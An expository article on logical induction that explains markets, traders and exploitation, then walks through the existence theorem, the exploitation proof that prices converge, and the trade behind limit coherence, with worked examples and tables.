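# How Properties of Logical Inductors Are Proved by Constructing Exploiting Traders

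## Logical inductors, traders and exploitation

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, defined the theory's central object, the logical inductor. A logical inductor is a procedure that revises the probabilities of all the sentences of a formal language every day and meets one condition. If each probability is the price of a bet on the sentence, no betting strategy that a computer can produce quickly will win without limit while risking only a limited sum. From this condition the paper derives many properties that one would want in a reasoner, nearly always by describing a betting strategy that would profit without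 limit if the property failed. These proofs rely on exact definitions of "bet", "quickly", "win" and "risk".

### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

Most people would give a probability of about one in ten to the claim that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of pi is a 7, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. The digit's value follows from the definition of pi, and a long enough computation would find it, but nobody has the computing power to finish that computation in a reasonable time. This is an example of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. It differs from uncertainty about a coin that landed out of sight, which no amount of thinking will remove.

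Ordinary probability theory does not allow the answer "one in ten". It requires $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the digit is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, arithmetic proves it, by an enormous calculation, and so also proves that $1+1=2$ implies $\phi$. So $\phi$ must be at least as probable as $1+1=2$, which has probability 1. If $\phi$ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives $\phi$ probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues make this argument for the 87,653rd digit, and they trace awareness of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

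Yuan describes the same obstacle in terms of models, the mathematical structures in which a given set of axioms holds. An assignment of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* if it obeys the usual laws of probability, and a coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 amounts to a probability distribution over their models. A provable sentence holds in all the models, so it gets probability 1 however long its proof is. Such an assignment can represent uncertainty only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, so it cannot represent uncertainty about a particular digit of pi.

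The classic defence of the laws of probability is about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in works published in 1931 and 1937, treated a probability of 30% as a willingness to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. If someone's probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can combine such bets into a Dutch book, a set of bets on which that person loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows the digit can also take money from anyone who says "one in ten". The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the standard implausibly strong, because the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Eells, and Ian Hacking before him, asked for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by limiting the bookmaker's computing time and risk.

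In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced logical induction, Nate Soares recounts that the group wanted one reasoner that could notice both patterns in what is provable and statistical patterns. For instance, it should notice that a program cannot output both 3 and 4, and that the digits of pi look random. Each ability was easy enough to achieve separately, but the simple algorithms for one seemed incompatible with those for the other. Scott Garrabrant arrived at logical inductors while trying to achieve both.

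### Markets, worlds and traders

The formal set-up begins with a slow, reliable source of theorems, like a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a public database. A *deductive process* models this source as a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ contains every sentence revealed by day $n$. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, and puts into $D_n$ every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Every theorem eventually appears, but one whose shortest proof is a billion characters long does not appear until day one billion.

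The reasoner's guesses form a *market*, a computable sequence of price lists $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \dots$, one for each day, in which every sentence has a rational price between 0 and 1. A share of $\phi$ is worth 1 dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. So $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) = 0.3$ means that on day $n$ a share of $\phi$ costs 30 cents and the reasoner gives $\phi$ a probability of 30%. Because the sequence only has to be computable, the program that produces the prices for day $n$ must finish but can take any amount of time. The prices don't have to be sensible either. For example, a sequence that prices every sentence at 50 cents on every day is a market.

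The value of a share in an unsettled sentence is not yet known, so the theory assigns it a separate value for each way the truth might still turn out. A *plausible world* on day $n$ is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects the logical connectives ("$\phi$ and $\psi$" is true exactly when both parts are, and so on) and makes every sentence in $D_n$ true. This test treats a sentence that begins with a quantifier as a single unit, so a world can be plausible today and still contradict arithmetic. In the first days of the PA example, some plausible worlds make "1+1=2" false, and some make the $10^{100}$th digit of pi both a 3 and a 7. Such worlds stop being plausible when the process reveals theorems that conflict with them. The definition uses this weak test because a computer can check whether truth values for any finite list of sentences pass it, whereas no program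 can check in general whether they are consistent with all of arithmetic.

A *trader* is a sequence of orders, one for each day. An order names some sentences and, for each of them, a number of shares to buy at that day's price. A negative number stands for a sale, and a trader may sell shares that it does not own. Suppose $\phi$ costs 40 cents on day 7 and $\psi$ costs 30 cents, and the order is to buy 3 shares of $\phi$ and sell 2 of $\psi$. The trader spends 1.20 dollars, takes in 60 cents, and ends up with $-0.6 + 3\phi - 2\psi$: a debt of 60 cents, three shares, and an obligation to pay 2 dollars if $\psi$ is true. In general an order for day $n$ that names $k$ sentences has the form

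$$T_n = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \xi_i \,(\phi_i - \phi_i^{*n}),$$

where $\phi_i^{*n}$ is the price of $\phi_i$ on day $n$ and $\xi_i$ is the number of shares. If one puts that day's prices in place of the sentences, the whole expression comes to zero. Every trade is therefore fair at the price of the day, and a trader comes out ahead only if its shares turn out to be worth something other than what they cost.

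The numbers $\xi_i$ can depend on prices. Each is an *expressible feature*, a formula that combines prices from day $n$ or earlier with rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and the reciprocal of $\max(1,x)$, which avoids division by zero. For example, $\max(0, \phi^{*6} - \psi^{*7})$ is 0.3 if $\phi$ cost 50 cents on day 6 and $\psi$ costs 20 cents on day 7, and 0 if $\phi$ was cheaper.

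With such formulas, a single order can cover every state the market might be in. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an order for day 5 that compares the price of $\phi$ with the price of its double negation $\neg\neg\phi$, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading an amount of each equal to the price difference. Suppose $\phi$ costs 40 cents and $\neg\neg\phi$ costs 50. The trader buys a tenth of a share of $\phi$ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of $\neg\neg\phi$ for 5. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the shares cancel and the trader keeps 1 cent, whatever anyone proves later.

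Orders must vary continuously with prices because a market may set its prices in response to the orders. Suppose $\chi$ is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys $\chi$ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above trades at every price. If a trader's orders are continuous and it buys at one price and sells at another, it must place an order of zero at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

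A sequence is *efficiently computable* if some program outputs its $n$th member in time at most polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$ steps. A trader must write its order for day $n$, including the formulas, within this limit. It does not have to compute the prices, which are put into the formulas afterwards. Polynomial time is a convenient choice. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, say that it is not crucial to the definition, and a stricter limit would give cruder inductors that run faster. Some limit is necessary, because a trader with as much time as the market could compute the day's price for a sentence like $\chi$ in advance, write a flat "buy" or "sell" into its order, and be right every time.

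### Exploitation

After $n$ days a trader holds the sum of its first $n$ orders, a bundle of cash or debt and of shares owned or owed. Its *plausible net worth* is the value of that bundle in a world that is plausible on day $n$. On any one day there is usually a range of such values, because different plausible worlds settle the open sentences differently. A trader *exploits* a market, relative to a deductive process, if the set of all these values,

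$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\},$$

is bounded below but not bounded above. Here $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ is the whole sequence of price lists and $\mathbb{W}$ is a world. "Bounded below" means that some fixed sum, perhaps 100 dollars, covers the worst loss in any plausible world on any day. "Not bounded above" means that for every sum, however large, there are a day and a world plausible on that day in which the trader is worth more. The floor has to hold in all plausible worlds, while the gain needs only one world at a time, so a trader can meet the definition without ever having a guaranteed profit. (Other definitions of exploitation are possible.)

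Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share a day. Let $t$ be the first day on which the deductive process reveals the sentence. Before day $t$, the sentence is false in some plausible world, and in that world the trader has lost everything it has paid. If $t$ is 100, its largest possible loss is 49.50 dollars, on day 99. From day $t$ on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so after $n$ days the trader's $n$ shares are worth $n$ dollars. It paid $n/2$ dollars for them, so it is $n/2$ dollars ahead, which is 50 dollars on day 100 and 500 dollars on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its loss never exceeds $t/2$ dollars while its gain grows without bound.

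The same plan fails for an *independent sentence*, one that the theory can neither prove nor refute. On every day, the sentence is still false in some plausible world, and in that world the trader's losses grow by 50 cents a day. The trader does not exploit the market because these losses have no bound.

A market can still misprice independent sentences relative to one another, as a second example from the 2016 paper shows. Let $\phi$ and $\psi$ be sentences such that PA proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but proves neither of them. Both are then independent, since a refutation of one would yield a proof of the other. A trader buys 10 shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and 10 shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total, and holds $-5 + 10\phi + 10\psi$. There are four cases, one for each assignment of truth values to $\phi$ and $\psi$.

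| $\phi$ | $\psi$ | Value of the 20 shares | Net worth | Plausible after the process reveals "$\phi$ or $\psi$"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 20 dollars | +15 dollars | yes |
| true | false | 10 dollars | +5 dollars | yes |
| false | true | 10 dollars | +5 dollars | yes |
| false | false | 0 dollars | −5 dollars | no |

Once the process reveals "$\phi$ or $\psi$", the last row disappears and the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead in every plausible world. It profits because a pair of shares, one of each sentence, costs 50 cents and is worth at least 1 dollar in each of these worlds. Nobody will ever prove either sentence on its own, so the trader would receive nothing if shares paid out only on proof. If the market keeps quoting these prices and the trader repeats the purchase every day, its net worth after $n$ days is at least $5n$ dollars in every world that remains plausible,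 and the most it could have lost before the process revealed "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is a fixed amount.

A *logical inductor* over a deductive process is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits relative to that process. If the process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict a theory such as PA, the market is a logical inductor over that theory. Neither of the two markets just described qualifies, because the traders that exploit them order a fixed number of shares in fixed sentences, and such an order takes almost no time to write down. A market can make mistakes for any finite time and still be a logical inductor. If a market moved the price of "1+1=2" from 50 cents to 1 dollar after a million days, it would have lost half a million dollars to the first trader, but a finite loss is not exploitation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians,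 gives essentially the same definition as the one in use ten years earlier.

### Logical inductors exist

The definitions alone do not guarantee that logical inductors exist, but the main theorem of the 2016 paper shows that for every deductive process there is a computable market that is a logical inductor over it. On each day, this market gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences.

The construction merges all the traders into one and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. A computer can list every efficiently computable trader by running through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, substituting an empty order whenever a program exceeds its limit. For the $k$th trader on the list and each whole-dollar budget $b$, the algorithm makes a copy that follows the trader's orders but scales them down, or stops, so that it never loses more than $b$ dollars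 in any plausible world. It adds up the copies with weights $2^{-k-b}$, admitting only the first $n$ traders on day $n$, so the combined trader can lose at most 2 dollars. If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does the combined one, because it includes a fixed fraction of a copy whose gains are unbounded, while the other copies together lose at most 2 dollars. The algorithm sets the day's prices using a rule that adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only sentences that cost 1 dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. A brute-force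 search finds rational prices close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Its total gain is therefore at most 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

*Defensive forecasting*, a 2005 paper on probability as a betting game, already used a similar pricing step for one event at a time. A gambler first commits to a stake that depends continuously on the probability $p$ that a forecaster will announce. The forecaster looks for a value of $p$ at which the stake is zero. If there is none, continuity means that the gambler bets on the same side at every $p$, and the forecaster announces 1 or 0, whichever makes that bet impossible to win. Either way, the gambler's capital never grows. When many sentences are traded at once, the order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so the pricing step needs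 Brouwer's theorem instead of the search for a zero.

Without the existence theorem, there might be no logical inductors, and a statement such as "All logical inductors have prices that converge" would then be true but empty. The danger is real in this field because some of the seventeen things that Garrabrant and colleagues list as wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty are incompatible. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method of approximation can meet three reasonable-sounding demands together: that it lead to beliefs that are coherent even in a weak sense, that avoid certainty where there is no proof, and that become certain of a universal claim as the reasoner sees all its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet just two of the seventeen, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and then proved that ten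 others follow.

MIRI called the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. It searches through price lists by brute force, which makes it very slow, but the theory needs it only to show that logical inductors exist. The proofs of the ten further properties rely on the criterion alone, so they hold for every logical inductor, including any built by other methods.

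## How an exploitation proof works: prices must converge

To prove that every logical inductor has some property, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that one lacks it and construct an efficiently computable trader that exploits that inductor, which contradicts the logical induction criterion. The Alignment Forum post *e roi lemma*, which walks through part of their paper, calls this the fully general strategy for proving that a logical inductor has a property.

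### The recipe

Carrying out the strategy in full comes to eight tasks:

1. Negate the property, that is, write out exactly what it means for the prices to lack it.
2. Extract from the negation a fixed margin $\varepsilon > 0$ and infinitely many days on which the prices are off by at least $\varepsilon$. Finitely many bad days would not do, because a finite loss is not exploitation. A shrinking margin may not do either: if the error on day $n$ is $2^{-n}$, a trader that deals in one share a day gains at most 1 dollar in total.
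3. Write down a trade that profits from the bad days, ignoring the restrictions on traders.
4. Replace every yes-or-no test in that trade with a continuous one.
5. Cap the number of shares that the trader holds or owes while their value is still open.
6. Show that the trader's net worth has a fixed floor in every plausible world on every day.
7. Show that its gains add up to infinity.
8. Check that a program can write the order for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

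The first three tasks give the idea of a proof, which often fits in a paragraph. When Garrabrant and colleagues introduce a property, they often sketch only these tasks, using a trader whose orders jump at a threshold, and leave the admissible trader to a later section or an appendix. Constructing the admissible trader is most of the work, and most of that work goes into the cap on shares. The theorem that prices converge illustrates all eight tasks well because its proof needs only the criterion and one small device for the fourth task.

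### A price that never settles

The convergence theorem states that for every sentence $\phi$ the limit

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$$

exists. It covers sentences that the theory proves, sentences that it refutes, and independent sentences.

Suppose the theorem fails, so that the prices of some sentence $\phi$ do not converge. Because these prices all lie between 0 and 1, they must keep coming arbitrarily close to at least two different values. Choose a rational number $p$ between two such values and a positive rational $\varepsilon$ small enough that both values lie more than $\varepsilon$ away from $p$. Then the price is below $p-\varepsilon$ on infinitely many days and above $p+\varepsilon$ on infinitely many days. For example, if the price alternates between 40 and 60 cents, we can choose $p = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.08$, which puts the two thresholds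 at 42 and 58 cents.

The trader buys one share when the price is below $p-\varepsilon$, sells it when the price is above $p+\varepsilon$, and repeats. Each round trip earns more than $2\varepsilon$. After a sale the trader holds no shares, so its profit is in cash and later proofs about $\phi$ can't change it. A share it still holds might turn out to be worthless, but that share cost less than $p-\varepsilon$, so the trader can never be down more than $p-\varepsilon$.

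This would already be exploitation if the trader were legitimate, but its order jumps from zero to one whole share as the price drops past $p-\varepsilon$, and a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices.

### Threshold indicators

The repair is to let the trader phase its orders in. For a rational number $\delta > 0$, the *threshold indicator* for "$x$ is greater than $y$" is

$$\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x > y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le y,\\ (x-y)/\delta & \text{if } y < x \le y+\delta,\\ 1 & \text{if } x > y+\delta. \end{cases}$$

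The indicator for "$x$ is greater than $y$" is 0 until $x$ passes $y$, then rises linearly to 1 over an interval of length $\delta$ and stays there. The indicator for "$x$ is less than $y$" is the same function with $x$ and $y$ swapped. Both are expressible features when $x$ and $y$ are, because the first is $(x-y)/\delta$ cut off at 0 and 1, and a trader can write the cut-offs using the maximum operation and multiplication by $-1$.

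As Garrabrant and colleagues note, the indicator gives no false positives, meaning that $x$ is greater than $y$ whenever the indicator is above 0. But it is small when $x$ is only slightly greater than $y$, which matters for where to put the threshold. Suppose the trader began buying only at $p-\varepsilon$, and the low prices approached that value from below, undershooting it by $2^{-n}$ on day $n$. The price would be below $p-\varepsilon$ infinitely often, but the orders would shrink so fast that their sum stayed finite. The trader therefore begins to buy at $p-\varepsilon/2$ and uses $\delta = \varepsilon/2$, so that the indicator reaches 1 by the time the price has fallen to $p-\varepsilon$. The indicator is then 1 on each of the infinitely many days when the price is below $p-\varepsilon$, and the trader still never buys at a price within $\varepsilon/2$ of $p$. It treats sales the same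 way on the other side of $p$.

### The running holding

Even if its trades are continuous in the prices, the trader can still risk unbounded losses. Suppose it buys a share every day the price is low and sells one every day the price is high. The price stays at 40 cents for 10 days, then at 60 cents for 10 days, then at each price for 100 days, then at each for 1,000 days, and so on. The first batch earns 2 dollars. The second costs 40 dollars before any of it is sold, so if $\phi$ is false the trader is 38 dollars down. It earns 20 dollars on that batch, then spends 400 on the next and is 378 dollars down. Every batch makes a profit, but if $\phi$ is independent, some plausible world always makes it false, and the trader's net worth in such worlds has no lower bound. Exploitation requires a lower bound, so a trader can profit on everything it buys and still fail to exploit the market. Nearly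 every exploitation proof has to deal with this problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues deal with it here by having the trader keep count of its shares. Write $q_n$ for the price of $\phi$ on day $n$, $t_n$ for the number of shares that the trader buys that day (negative for a sale), and $H_n$ for the number it holds afterwards. Start with $t_1 = H_1 = 0$, and for each later day put

$$t_n = (1 - H_{n-1})\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\varepsilon/2}\big(q_n < p-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big) \;-\; H_{n-1}\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\varepsilon/2}\big(q_n > p+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big), \qquad H_n = H_{n-1} + t_n.$$

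When the price is low, the trader buys some fraction of the amount it needs to reach one full share. When the price is high, it sells some fraction of its holding, and when the price is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $p$, it does nothing. Its holding $H_n$ therefore always stays between 0 and 1.

With $p = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.08$ again, the trader starts buying below 46 cents and buys enough to hold a full share at 42 or less. It starts selling above 54 cents and sells everything at 58 or more. If the price is 44 cents two days in a row, the indicator is one half both days, so the trader buys half a share and then half of the remaining half, and holds 0.75. At 50 cents it does nothing. At 57 cents the indicator is three quarters, so it sells 0.5625 of a share. It sells the remaining 0.1875 when the price reaches 60 cents. It paid 33 cents and received about 43.3, so it ends with no shares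 and a profit of about 10.3 cents.

### Why this trader exploits the market

The trader pays $t_i q_i$ on day $i$, so after $n$ days its cash is $-\sum_{i\le n} t_i q_i$. In a world $\mathbb{W}$, its shares are worth $H_n\cdot\mathbb{W}(\phi)$, where $\mathbb{W}(\phi)$ is 1 if $\phi$ is true in $\mathbb{W}$ and 0 if it is false.

To see how its net worth behaves, compare each price with $p$. Since $-q_i = (p - q_i) - p$, the cash equals

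$$\sum_{i\le n} t_i\,(p-q_i) \;-\; p\sum_{i\le n} t_i \;=\; \sum_{i\le n} t_i\,(p-q_i) \;-\; p\,H_n,$$

because the purchases minus the sales add up to the current holding. Adding the value of the shares gives

$$\text{net worth} \;=\; H_n\,\big(\mathbb{W}(\phi) - p\big) \;+\; \sum_{i\le n} t_i\,(p - q_i).$$

The first term is what the trader's current holding would have gained or lost if the trader had paid $p$ for it. The sum adds up how much better than $p$ the trader's price was on each purchase and sale. Only the first term depends on whether $\phi$ is true.

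The holding lies between 0 and 1, so the first term is never less than $-p$. In the sum, every entry is positive or zero. The trader buys only when $q_i$ is below $p - \varepsilon/2$, which makes both factors positive, and sells only when $q_i$ is above $p+\varepsilon/2$, which makes both negative. In each case the price is at least $\varepsilon/2$ away from $p$, so the entry is at least $|t_i|\cdot\varepsilon/2$. Hence, in every world,

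$$\text{net worth} \;\ge\; -p \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{i\le n} |t_i|.$$

The trader's worth therefore never falls below $-p$, which gives the floor that exploitation requires. The unlimited gains come from the volume of trade, $\sum |t_i|$. Whenever the price is below $p-\varepsilon$, the trader buys until it holds exactly 1 share, and whenever the price is above $p+\varepsilon$, it sells until it holds exactly 0. By assumption both happen infinitely often, so the holding goes from 0 to 1 and back infinitely many times. Each round trip moves at least two shares, one in and one out, and so adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the lower bound on the trader's worth. After $k$ round trips the trader is worth at least $k\varepsilon - p$, which grows without limit. The sketched trader was sure of more than $2\varepsilon$ a cycle, so phasing the orders in at most halves the guaranteed profit,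 and a constant factor makes no difference to a proof of exploitation.

With a price of 60 cents on odd days and 40 cents on even days, the account runs as follows.

| Day | Price | Trade | Shares held | Cash | Net worth if $\phi$ is true | Net worth if $\phi$ is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | none | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | buy 1 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | sell 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
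| 4 | 0.40 | buy 1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.60 | sell 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.40 | buy 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.60 | sell 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The trader's largest possible loss is 40 cents, on day 2, if $\phi$ is false. It gains 20 cents with every cycle, and from day 5 on it is never behind in any world. The identity splits each entry into the gain from trading at prices better than $p$ and the value of the shares held, measured relative to $p$. On day 4, for example, the trader has gained 30 cents from three trades at 10 cents better than $p$, and the share it holds is worth either 50 cents more or 50 cents less than $p$, so it is either 80 cents up or 20 cents down.

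This trader does more than exploitation requires, since its net worth grows without limit in every world, including those the deductive process has already ruled out. The proof assumes only that some world is still plausible on each day, which holds as long as the process does not reveal a contradiction. The theorem therefore also covers independent sentences, because the trader profits by selling at a later, higher price and does not need the sentence to be proved or disproved.

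For the same reason, the theorem gives no information about where the price settles. A market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever has a convergent price, and with $p = 0.5$ the trader above would never place an order. Ruling out that market requires an argument that uses the deductive process.

The criterion also requires more than convergence. Suppose the price of $\phi$ is $0.5 + 1/n$ on odd days and $0.5 - 1/n$ on even days, from day 3 on. This price converges to 0.5, so a trader with a fixed $\varepsilon$ eventually stops trading. But a trader can move its thresholds toward 0.5 over time, for example by using $\varepsilon_n = 1/(2n)$ on day $n$. It then trades a full share every day after its first purchase, at a price $1/n$ better than 0.5. The sum of $1/n$ diverges, so its net worth grows without limit, and because its holding stays between 0 and 1, its net worth never drops below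 $-0.5$. The market is therefore not a logical inductor, although its price for $\phi$ converges. If the swings were $1/n^2$ instead, this trader's total gain would be finite.

### Keeping the order short

The last task is to check that a program can write the order for day $n$ in polynomial time, which is less obvious because of the running holding. The trader writes its orders without seeing the prices, so it cannot look up how many shares it has and must express $H_{n-1}$ as a formula in all the earlier prices. The market is computable, but the trader has only polynomial time, and the algorithm in the 2016 paper takes at least double-exponential time to compute the prices, according to *e roi lemma*.

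If the program wrote the formula out by substitution, the length would triple each day, because the expression for $H_n$ contains $H_{n-1}$ once directly and twice more inside $t_n$. By day 40 the order would contain more than $10^{18}$ copies of the starting value, and the program would eventually exceed any polynomial limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by letting traders name intermediate results. In their notation for expressible features, an order can have several lines, each defining a variable in terms of earlier ones, with a last line that returns the order. The order for day $n$ can then use a few short lines for each day up to $n$, including one that defines that day's trade from the previous holding and one that defines the new holding from the trade. Each line refers to the previous holding by name, however often it occurs. The program rewrites the whole history each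 day, which takes about $3n$ lines. Each line contains the sentence $\phi$, the constants and some day numbers, and only the day numbers get longer as $n$ grows, because they have more digits. The order for day $n$ is therefore roughly $n \log n$ symbols long and can easily be written in polynomial time. It would even fit the limit of $n^2$ steps that the paper mentions as an example of a stricter notion of efficiency.

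This particular trader can also avoid the growth in length by rearranging its recursion. If $b_n$ and $s_n$ are the buying and selling indicators on day $n$, then $H_n = b_n + (1 - b_n - s_n)\,H_{n-1}$. The old holding occurs only once in this form, so substitution would no longer multiply its length. Traders with more complicated holdings can seldom be rewritten this way, and the paper's proofs use named variables, a technique it calls dynamic programming for traders. This lets a trader refer to any of its own past trades with polynomial overhead, provided that it could compute each order efficiently given the earlier ones. The trader in *e roi lemma* similarly caches intermediate results, because it runs copies of many other traders and has to recompute each copy's budget every day.

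### Constants that nobody knows

The program for this trader has the sentence $\phi$ and the numbers $p$ and $\varepsilon$ written into it. If a market's price for some sentence kept swinging, nobody might be able to tell which sentence it was or between which values it swung. The proof still works, because the criterion requires that *no* efficiently computable trader exploit the market, and the program with the right values exists even if nobody can identify it. There is one such trader for every choice of $\phi$, $p$ and $\varepsilon$, so if the price of any sentence failed to converge, one of them would exploit the market. If a price does converge, each trader betting on it makes only finitely many round trips, and its gains stay finite.

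The built-in numbers don't stop the trader from running in polynomial time. Polynomial time restricts how the running time grows with $n$, and a fixed piece of text in the program, however long, adds the same amount every day. The paper often relies on this. To show, for example, that the price of a given theorem tends to 1, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that its limit is less than $1 - \varepsilon$. From some day $s$ on, the price is then always below $1 - \varepsilon$, and the deductive process has revealed enough to settle the theorem. Their trader has $s$ written into it, although there may be no way to work out what $s$ is. It does nothing until day $s$ and buys one share a day from then on.

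Only a finite amount of information can be built in like this. A trader can contain a million day numbers, but it cannot contain the infinite list of days on which the price will be low unless a fast program can generate that list. The convergence trader therefore reacts to prices. Its formula depends on the current price, so it needs no list of days, and the program has to supply only the three constants.

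So the proof shows that an exploiting trader would exist without identifying it. In this case, though, one can describe a single trader that covers every possibility. A program can list all the combinations of $\phi$, $p$ and $\varepsilon$, writing down the $k$th in time polynomial in $k$. The single trader merges the convergence traders for all these combinations, much as the existence proof merges all efficient traders. It starts the $k$th copy on day $k$ and scales that copy's orders by $2^{-k}$. On day $n$ it has to write out only $n$ copies, each of polynomial length, and it can never lose more than 1 dollar. It exploits every market in which the price of some sentence fails to converge.

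The proof doesn't give a date by which a price will have settled, even though it constructs the trader explicitly. The trader's losses are bounded and it doesn't exploit the market, so its gains must also be bounded, by some $B$. The bound on net worth then allows at most $(B+p)/\varepsilon$ round trips across the gap between $p-\varepsilon$ and $p+\varepsilon$. The logical induction criterion guarantees that $B$ exists but doesn't give its value. Even if we knew $B$, it would limit only the number of round trips, not how late the last one could happen. In general, no computable function gives such dates.

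### The same trade on a moving target

Garrabrant and colleagues give a second proof of convergence, only a few lines long, that uses a theorem called Preemptive Learning. The theorem concerns an efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$. Suppose that, for all large $n$, the price of $\phi_n$ is at least $b$ on day $n$ or some later day. Then the price of $\phi_n$ must already be at least $b$ on day $n$, up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. Now let every sentence in the sequence be the same $\phi$. If the price of $\phi$ returned to 60 cents infinitely often, it would have to be near 60 cents or higher on every sufficiently late day, so it could not also return to 40 cents infinitely often.

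The trader again buys low and sells high, with indicators that start half a margin early on both sides. But it now buys a different sentence on each bad day and must wait for that sentence's own price to rise, which may happen long after the next purchase. A cap of one share in one sentence therefore no longer controls the risk. Suppose the trader spends 1 dollar every day, and what it buys on day $k$ can be sold for 2 dollars, but only on day $4k$. Every purchase eventually doubles its money, but by day $n$ the trader has spent $n$ dollars and has had time to sell only about a quarter of its purchases, for about $n/2$ dollars. It is about $n/2$ dollars behind, and the gap keeps growing.

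## Trading on logical relations between sentences

The convergence proof shows that each sentence's price approaches a limit, but it covers one sentence at a time, so it doesn't rule out inconsistent limits, such as 70 cents for a sentence and 60 for its negation. Ruling these out requires traders that trade in several sentences at once and profit from the mismatch.

### Coherence of the limiting prices

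The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that numbers assigned to sentences come from a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with a theory $\Gamma$, such as PA, if they meet three conditions. For the limiting prices, these are:

- if $\Gamma$ proves $\phi$, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) = 1$;
- if $\Gamma$ refutes $\phi$, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) = 0$;
- if $\Gamma$ proves that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are not both true, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi\vee\psi) = \mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) + \mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi)$.

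*Limit coherence* is the theorem that the limiting prices of every logical inductor meet all three conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove it with a separate trader for each way in which a condition could fail. If the price of a theorem settles below 1 dollar, the trader already described buys one share a day from some late day on. If the price of a refuted sentence settles at 4 cents, another trader sells one share a day and keeps the 4 cents, because the share it owes is worthless.

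The proof of the condition on exclusive sentences uses a trade in three sentences. Suppose $\phi$ and $\psi$ cost 30 cents each while "$\phi$ or $\psi$" costs 50 cents. The trader buys a share of the disjunction for 50 cents, sells one share each of $\phi$ and $\psi$ for 60 cents in total, and is left with 10 cents.

| $\phi$ | $\psi$ | Value of the share of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" | Owed on the two shares sold | Net worth |
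|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 1 dollar | 1 dollar | +0.10 |
| false | true | 1 dollar | 1 dollar | +0.10 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| true | true | 1 dollar | 2 dollars | −0.90 |

Once the process shows that $\phi$ and $\psi$ exclude each other, the last row disappears and the trader is guaranteed the 10 cents. If the disjunction costs 70 cents instead, the trader sells it and buys the other two, which again leaves 10 cents in the first three rows and 1.10 dollars in the last. This reversed trade never loses, so the trader can make it without waiting for a proof that the sentences are exclusive. Therefore, in the limit, a disjunction of any two sentences, exclusive or not, cannot cost more than the two together.

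In the 50-cent case, the order for day $n$ is

$$T_n = \big((\phi\vee\psi) - (\phi\vee\psi)^{*n}\big) - \big(\phi-\phi^{*n}\big) - \big(\psi-\psi^{*n}\big)$$

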